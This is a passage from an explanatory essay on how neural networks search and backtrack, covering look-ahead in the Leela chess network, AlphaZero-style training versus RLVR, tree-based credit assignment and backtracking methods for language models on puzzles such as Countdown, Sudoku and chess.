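When the Sokoban network abandons a path, new activations replace the old ones. Its 96 channels hold 9,600 numbers on a 10 × 10 board, no matter how long it has been planning. By contrast, when a language model abandons a calculation such as 2 × 5, those tokens stay in its input.

Overwriting avoids some difficulties of written backtracking. The Sokoban network stores each junction's alternatives at that square, so it does not have to find an earlier state in a long text and copy it correctly. It can also gain time by walking in a circle without lengthening its record, whereas a language model has to write more tokens.

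But the network keeps no list of failed paths. In the example above, the failed path didn't grow back because the wall kept producing negative numbers. If the reason for a failure were less visible on the board, the network might build the same path again. A language model can reread its failed attempt and use what it learned, although it often does so badly.

The Sokoban network can revise only its plan. Once it has pushed a box into a corner, changing its activations cannot undo the push.

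### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, normally runs Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in a single pass. Reinforcement learning shaped it only indirectly, because it learned by imitating searches that an earlier Leela model had run.

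Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, information stored at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

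The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They altered each board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice of move changed but the weaker version's hardly did. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original board while replacing the activations at one square with those from the altered board.

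Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move (ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability) by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

One attention unit in the network often carries information from the third move's destination square back to the first move's. Cutting only the connection between those two squares, out of the unit's 4,096, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network, but this shows only that the information is present. Patching and cutting connections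 both show that information about the third move's square affects the choice of the first move.

In these experiments, Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. The results are therefore evidence of look-ahead, but not of search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles, each with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting information about the third move in one line often made the chess network Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This suggests that both lines influence the decision. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

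### The dispute over learned search

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a reply posted on the LessWrong forum by the user p.b. (2024), makes that distinction its main point. It argues that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves, such as an arrangement of pieces in which a knight sacrifice opens a line for a rook. The rook's destination would be part of the pattern, so patching that square would change Leela's choice even if the network had no general method for working through sequences of moves.

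To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. In 1,895 problems with only one winning move, Leela's policy chose that move slightly more than half the time. If it had calculated the solution, longer checkmates should have been harder, but it solved them more often than shorter ones. For the checkmates it solved, Leela's estimated chance of winning averaged about 40%, well short of certainty, compared with 30% for those it missed.

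Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often chose the right first move by luck, because it looked natural. The original study had tried to avoid this by removing puzzles that the weaker network could solve. The two sides partly agree. According to p.b., the results are compatible with occasional look-ahead alongside a lot of pattern recognition, and Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength. The patching results show that Leela uses information about a later move, but they don't show how general its method is.

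### Correct moves that the final layer overrides

Even if look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied which move the same Leela network favoured after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations to the part of the network that chooses a move, a technique called the logit lens.

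In one puzzle, the correct move gives up a rook on g4 to win more material later. The table shows the probability of each of three moves after different layers, numbered 0 to 14, and Leela's estimate of the player's chance of winning after each move.

| Move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Final output | Estimated chance of winning after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (correct) | 72% | 88% | 61% | 12% | 97.9% |
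| Rook to f1 | 0.5% | 2% | 17% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5% | 23% | 0.9% |

The correct move ranks first from layer 4 to layer 13, then drops to third in the last layer. Before any move, Leela estimated the player's chance of winning at only 4.5%. A low estimate for the current position, like those in the test with composed problems, can therefore coexist with a strong preference for the winning move inside the policy.

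Sandmann and colleagues define forgotten puzzles as those that an intermediate layer solves but the final output does not. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%. Judging from the paper's other figures, about 450 were forgotten puzzles, or roughly two-fifths of those the network failed to solve. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in other Leela networks.

The team applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to a larger collection, which gave 23,601 solved and 8,648 forgotten puzzles. An intermediate layer could have picked the right first move by luck, so they kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves were played. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network lost the solution only at the last feed-forward step, the final calculation before its output.

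The team repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Cutting the same attention connection again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In 29.9% of the puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, cutting the connection removed that move from first place. This is causal evidence that look-ahead supported at least some of the moves the network later rejected. Probes also found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, but this evidence is only correlational.

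### Why safe play can win out

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of look-ahead. They call this preference a prior, which is a broader use of the word than among Go programmers, who use it for a policy network's output.

To measure it, they used formulas from the chess program Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

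average change = Σ π(m) × [score after move m − score now],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift coincides with the overrides but does not prove that it causes them.

To test for a causal effect, the team tried to reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats by adding a fixed vector to the activations after layer 13. The network then solved 92.4% of the puzzles in the general set, up from 88.6%, and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Adding a random vector of the same magnitude helped much less.

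The intervention shows that reducing the weight on safety can restore a rejected move, but not that safety is the only cause, because the same change also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved and made the network fail 129 that it had solved. The intervention may work partly by making Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because many require sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues don't explain how the last layer carries out the override.

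### The role of the training target

Leela's policy learned to match the share of visits that each move received in a search, as in AlphaZero, rather than to solve puzzles. Its training could therefore have rewarded the overrides. To check, the researchers ran the forgotten puzzles through the search used to create training data. The correct move received 93.1% of visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, the policy after layer 13 was closer to the search's visit shares than the final output was.

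If these positions had appeared in training, the target would have pushed the network towards the solution. They probably never did, so the network applied a preference that worked well in the positions it had learned from. The last layer makes the network much stronger in ordinary play. In a tournament between the layers, the full network had a chess rating of 2,268, compared with 1,670 when the moves came from layer 13.

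With enough Monte Carlo tree search, Leela solves the forgotten puzzles, because the search evaluates the positions that follow the sacrifice. But it needs more search when it starts from the final layer's move probabilities than from layer 13's. On puzzles that the policy already solves, the final layer's probabilities make the search more efficient.

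## Ways to repair backtracking, and the limits of borrowing from game programs

Leela's search can find a good move that its network rates poorly, and training on the search results can then improve the network. The same loop would be useful for language models, but it depends on several things that search in text lacks.

### How AlphaZero's training differs from RLVR

| | AlphaZero | RLVR on written traces |
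|---|---|---|
| Record of the search | The program stores every position and its visit count | The trace is the only record |
| Effect of a move | The rules give the exact new position | The model works out the new state and may get it wrong |
| Final result | Exact under the game's scoring rules | Exact if the checker is reliable |
| Training target | Better move probabilities for each position, plus the game's result | One reward for the whole trace |
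| Value estimate | A network trained on the results of self-play games | In GRPO, only the group's average reward |

The most important difference is the training target. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, explains that tree search finds a better choice for each position, and the network learns to imitate that choice. The search doesn't try to work out which moves won the game. Suppose such a program played Countdown and its network gave 2 × 5 a prior of 40%. The search would soon find that every ending below {3, 10} fails, and might give 2 × 5 only 5% of its visits. Training would then lower the prior towards 5%, whatever happened later in the game. RLVR instead rewards 2 × 5 along with everything else in an attempt that later recovers and succeeds.

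These targets are only as good as the search, and KataGo's misjudgment of rings shows that even a very long search can fail when its values are wrong. AlphaZero's search also has to visit the same move many times, because its selection rule compares visit counts. Jang points out that a language model will hardly ever sample the same step twice. If each token in a 20-token step had a 70% chance of repeating, the whole step would repeat less than once in a thousand samples. The search would count two wordings of "multiply 2 by 5" as different moves, and could spend many passes on rewordings of one dead end.

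*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces separate counts for each piece of text with learned counts that related steps share. The method did better than strong MCTS baselines on search tasks and on mathematics with tools. However, according to the paper, training with tree search can bring only modest gains over GRPO-style methods.

### Tree search during training

Early in developing R1, DeepSeek tried a training loop like AlphaZero's. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team divided answers into smaller parts and used MCTS, guided by a pretrained value model, to find answers to a set of questions. It then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

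The number of possible continuations was one obstacle. Jang puts the number of move sequences in Go at roughly 361³⁰⁰, or 10⁷⁶⁷. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 3,000 tokens, though nearly all are nonsense. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that this could leave the model stuck in local optima, solutions that no small change improves.

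The other obstacle was the value model, which guided every step of the search, so its errors affected the resulting text. DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge small steps accurately. The team concluded that MCTS can help a finished model answer questions, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own searches remained a major challenge.

Later work had more success by relying less on a value model. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used MCTS, with no learned value model, while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The search scored steps by checking the answers they led to, and chose where to continue by comparing all the unfinished branches in the tree. When it found no correct answer, the model was trained on the wrong attempt in which it was most confident. To save computation, *DeepSearch* searched only on problems that the model solved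 in less than a quarter of its ordinary attempts. The trained model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended ordinary training.

DeepSearch still gives some credit to wrong turns, because it scores each step in a correct solution by how far along the path the step lies. In a five-step solution, the last step gets 1 and the first gets 0.2, even if the first step is a mistake that the model later corrects. The experiment also started from a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that search would have worked in DeepSeek's setting.

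A smaller experiment came closer to AlphaZero's method. *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (at2005, 2026) describes training a language model to imitate the results of its own tree searches. A Korean summary, *PPO를 활용한 언어 모델의 Tree Search Distillation*, reports that this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Countdown from 3.1% to 11.3%, without search at test time. Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) reached 8.4%. On grade-school mathematics, the two methods differed little. at2005 acknowledges that tree search uses more computation than GRPO for each training example, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

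### Giving each branch its own credit

Researchers can also use AlphaZero's tree structure without the rest of its method. The model generates several continuations from the same partial text instead of separate attempts, and training compares their results. According to *CATPO* (2026), TreeRPO was the first method to use this branching in reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts.

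Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5. Four start with 2 + 3, and three of these succeed. The other four start with 2 × 5 and reach {3, 10}. From there, two go back to the start, and one of them succeeds. The other two keep combining 3 and 10. A simple method scores each choice by the success rate that follows it, minus the average success rate at that branching point.

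| Choice | Success rate after it | Average at the branching point | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 at the start | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 | +0.25 |
| 2 × 5 at the start | 1 of 4 | 4 of 8 | −0.25 |
| Going back from {3, 10} | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | +0.25 |
| Continuing from {3, 10} | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 | −0.25 |

GRPO would give every token in the recovered attempt an advantage of +1, including the mistaken 2 × 5. The tree instead discourages the mistake and rewards the return. It also saves computation because attempts share tokens. Eight attempts of 2,000 tokens take 16,000 tokens if generated separately, but only 9,000 if they share their first 1,000.

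*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines comparisons within and across trees to make training more stable. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2026) report that their tree method reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO in a similar amount of time. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, using models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

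Small trees still give noisy credit. If two branches are equally good and each has four continuations that succeed half the time, their measured success rates will differ by at least 50 percentage points in 29% of cases. Some methods branch where the model is most uncertain, but *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that this uncertainty may only be about how to phrase a step. Branching there wastes attempts, while a choice between a good and a bad move may be worth branching on even if the model is fairly sure which to choose.

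### Training a model to signal a mistake

Better credit assignment helps only if the model sometimes backtracks. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) taught small Llama models to write a special marker after a mistake. Half of their 500,000 Countdown training examples were correct solutions. Each of the rest contained the start of a correct solution, followed by one wrong step and the marker. They excluded the wrong step from the training loss so that the models would learn to mark mistakes without learning to make them.

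When the model solves a puzzle, an outside program samples N continuations. It takes about √N of those that contain the marker, deletes their last step and has the model continue from there. At the end, it returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. Because the program deletes the failed step, the model doesn't have to find and copy an earlier state, and the failed step can't influence what the model writes next.

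These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model on puzzles with targets it had not seen in training:

| Training examples | How the model solved the puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | One attempt | 28.9% |
| With mistakes and markers | One attempt | 27.1% |
| With mistakes and markers | 32 samples, no going back | 72.1% |
| With mistakes and markers | 32 samples, going back once | 73.8% |

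Nearly all of the improvement came from sampling many continuations and choosing among them. Backtracking added less than two percentage points. The marker seems to have been most useful for deciding which samples to reject. A separately trained reward model did much worse at this, reaching only 27.0% when it chose among 32 solutions. Allowing the model to backtrack more than once helped little, because the later attempts were too similar.

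The mistakes in the training data may explain why backtracking mattered so little. Only a fifth were legal moves that led away from the solution. The rest were arithmetic errors or steps that used unavailable numbers, which a model can recognise without looking ahead. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own successful searches, and after one round its single-attempt accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points. This kind of training could therefore give a model much of the benefit of search on its first attempt. In the published version, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also report improvements in finding paths through mazes.

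### Learning where to return

Going back one step is not enough when the mistake came earlier. *Search, Fail, Recover* trains a model to name the step to return to. The model first learns from correct solutions, then explores while an exact checker labels its steps. If a branch leaves a sound path after step 3 and fails at step 6, the training example teaches the model to return to step 3. When the trained model names a step, the software removes the text after it and adds a short note on what failed.

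In the clearest test, a 600-million-parameter model searched a hidden graph that revealed only the moves available from its current point. After training on correct paths alone, it reached the goal in 3.8% of cases. After also training on failed branches, it succeeded in 76.5% and backtracked about twice per problem. Nearly half of these backtracks returned to exactly the point where the path had gone wrong.

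On 4 × 4 Sudoku with mixed difficulty, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 65% of puzzles after training on correct solutions and 82% after the full method. A fresh copy of the model solved 69–74% after training once on all the examples that the full method had collected. This suggests that alternating between exploration and training helps by keeping the examples matched to the model's current mistakes.

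Backtracking explains less of the gain on Blocksworld, a task in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The full method raised the success rate from 29% to 50%, but backtracking helped in just over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only this method solved. The model probably gained most from the extra successful examples it found while exploring. The extra training on failed branches usually lowered accuracy, even though on Sudoku it improved the model's choice of where to return. Choosing the right return point therefore did not ensure that the model would continue well from there. All of these tasks had exact checkers, which most open-ended reasoning lacks.

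### Backtracking with an unreliable evaluator

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) ask what a program can do when its evaluator of unfinished answers makes mistakes. They want the program to produce each complete answer y with probability proportional to π(y) × τ(y), where π is the language model's policy and τ scores complete answers, for example 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. This goal preserves the variety among the model's correct answers.

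The true value of an unfinished answer is the average τ over the model's continuations of it. If the evaluator's values were exact, the program could write one step at a time, choosing each with probability proportional to the model's probability for the step times the value of the state it leads to. But small errors in the values can add up. Suppose answers consist of the letters a, b and c, any answer containing c is wrong, and the evaluator overrates every unfinished answer that ends in a by 10%. The program then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters the number of a's would be nearly five standard deviations too high.

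Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, lets the program delete steps as well as add them. If V(s) is the evaluator's estimate for state s, the program chooses its next move with these weights:

- adding a step that leads to s′: π(s′ | s) × V(s′)
- deleting the last step: V(s)

The program also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires. In the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5, suppose the model chooses uniformly among the legal moves, and the evaluator is exact except that it gives {3, 10} a value of 0.2 because that state contains the target. The program then enters this dead end 19% of the time. All three endings from there score 0, so the only move with a positive weight is to go back, and a program that could only add steps would be stuck.

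Overrating a state makes the program enter it more often but also raises the weight for leaving it. In the long run these effects cancel, so errors in scoring unfinished states don't change the relative probabilities of complete answers if the scores of complete answers are exact.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove how long this takes. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and an answer has H steps, the program needs about

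H² × (1 + ε)⁴

moves, ignoring constants and logarithms. The H² arises because, with exact values, the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward. The program therefore wanders up and down the tree with no overall direction, and such a walk needs about H² moves to cover H levels. It may also stop at an unfinished answer, in which case it has to run again, up to about H times, though a modified version avoids this extra cost. If estimates are off by at most a factor of two, the formula gives 14,400 moves for an answer of 30 steps, but 144 million if each of 3,000 tokens counts as a step.

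The proof doesn't cover the evaluator in the Countdown example, because the true value of {3, 10} is zero and 0.2 is not within any finite factor of zero. The program escapes that dead end because the exact scores are only one step away. If an evaluator overrated a whole region of dead ends, as KataGo's network overrates many positions with a doomed ring, the program could spend a long time there. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for estimates that are accurate on average, but the number of moves then grows with H⁵.

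In experiments with small models, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than two common sampling methods when completing strings of brackets. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote tests for Python functions, VGB matched the desired range of test lengths more closely than the version that only adds steps. These improvements mostly required more computation.

### When undoing a move is free

Most of these methods let the model return reliably to an earlier state, but the model still has to judge when to do so. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* tested eight open models from 2025 on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model drew a path across a grid one move at a time, following rules about the cells the path crossed. The software listed the legal moves and restored the earlier state exactly whenever a model undid a move.

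The weaker models used this option heavily. Magistral Small typically made about 2.2 moves for each step in its final path, while GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest model tested, made about 1.2. With only 500 puzzles, the weaker models' small gains in accuracy could be due to chance, but GPT-OSS 120B's drop from 16.0% to 10.2% is less likely to be. That model finished more puzzles, but the share of its finished paths that obeyed all the rules fell from about 19% to 11%.

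GPT-OSS 120B rarely backtracked, so repeated reversals probably don't explain its drop in accuracy. The researchers suggest that its training rewarded confident answers and discouraged correction. They also consider whether it learned to solve such puzzles in a particular format, because its accuracy had already fallen when it had to give one move at a time instead of a whole path. Across the models, paths became shorter when moves could be undone, although harder puzzles need longer paths. The models seem to have undone moves to reach the end more directly, and seldom to look for a path that satisfied more rules.

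### What better rewards did not teach about chess

Chess programs can score every move, so they can provide a much more detailed reward than a check of the final result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. One reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other move. The second, a dense reward, was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by a chess network that solved 95.4% of such puzzles.

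The dense reward generally worked better, and two of the models failed completely without it. But every model levelled off at solving 25–30% of puzzles, well below the 60–80% that Hwang and colleagues give for human experts. Fine-tuning on 1,000 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning didn't raise this limit, and it made the Llama model worse.

The models seem to have lacked basic knowledge of chess. Before this training, Hwang and colleagues gave them a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting board. All of them scored 0%, though the compact notation they had to use may have made the task harder. The instruction-tuned versions picked the better of two moves 52–54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A dense reward scores the move a model chose, but doesn't show it where the pieces will stand after the next three moves. AlphaZero doesn't have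 to learn this from its reward, because its search computes each new position from the rules of the game.

Teaching chess before applying reinforcement learning seems to help. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on discussions of chess, then on good examples from games between language models, and finally trained it using GRPO with rewards from Stockfish. When given a list of legal moves, the model rose from near the bottom of their ranking to first among models that don't reason at length. The models that Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned on chess data also improved greatly under reinforcement learning.

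Knowing the rules was still not enough for strong play. In Liu and colleagues' tests, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could identify pieces and list their legal moves almost perfectly. But none of the 13 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at about the level of an average human player.
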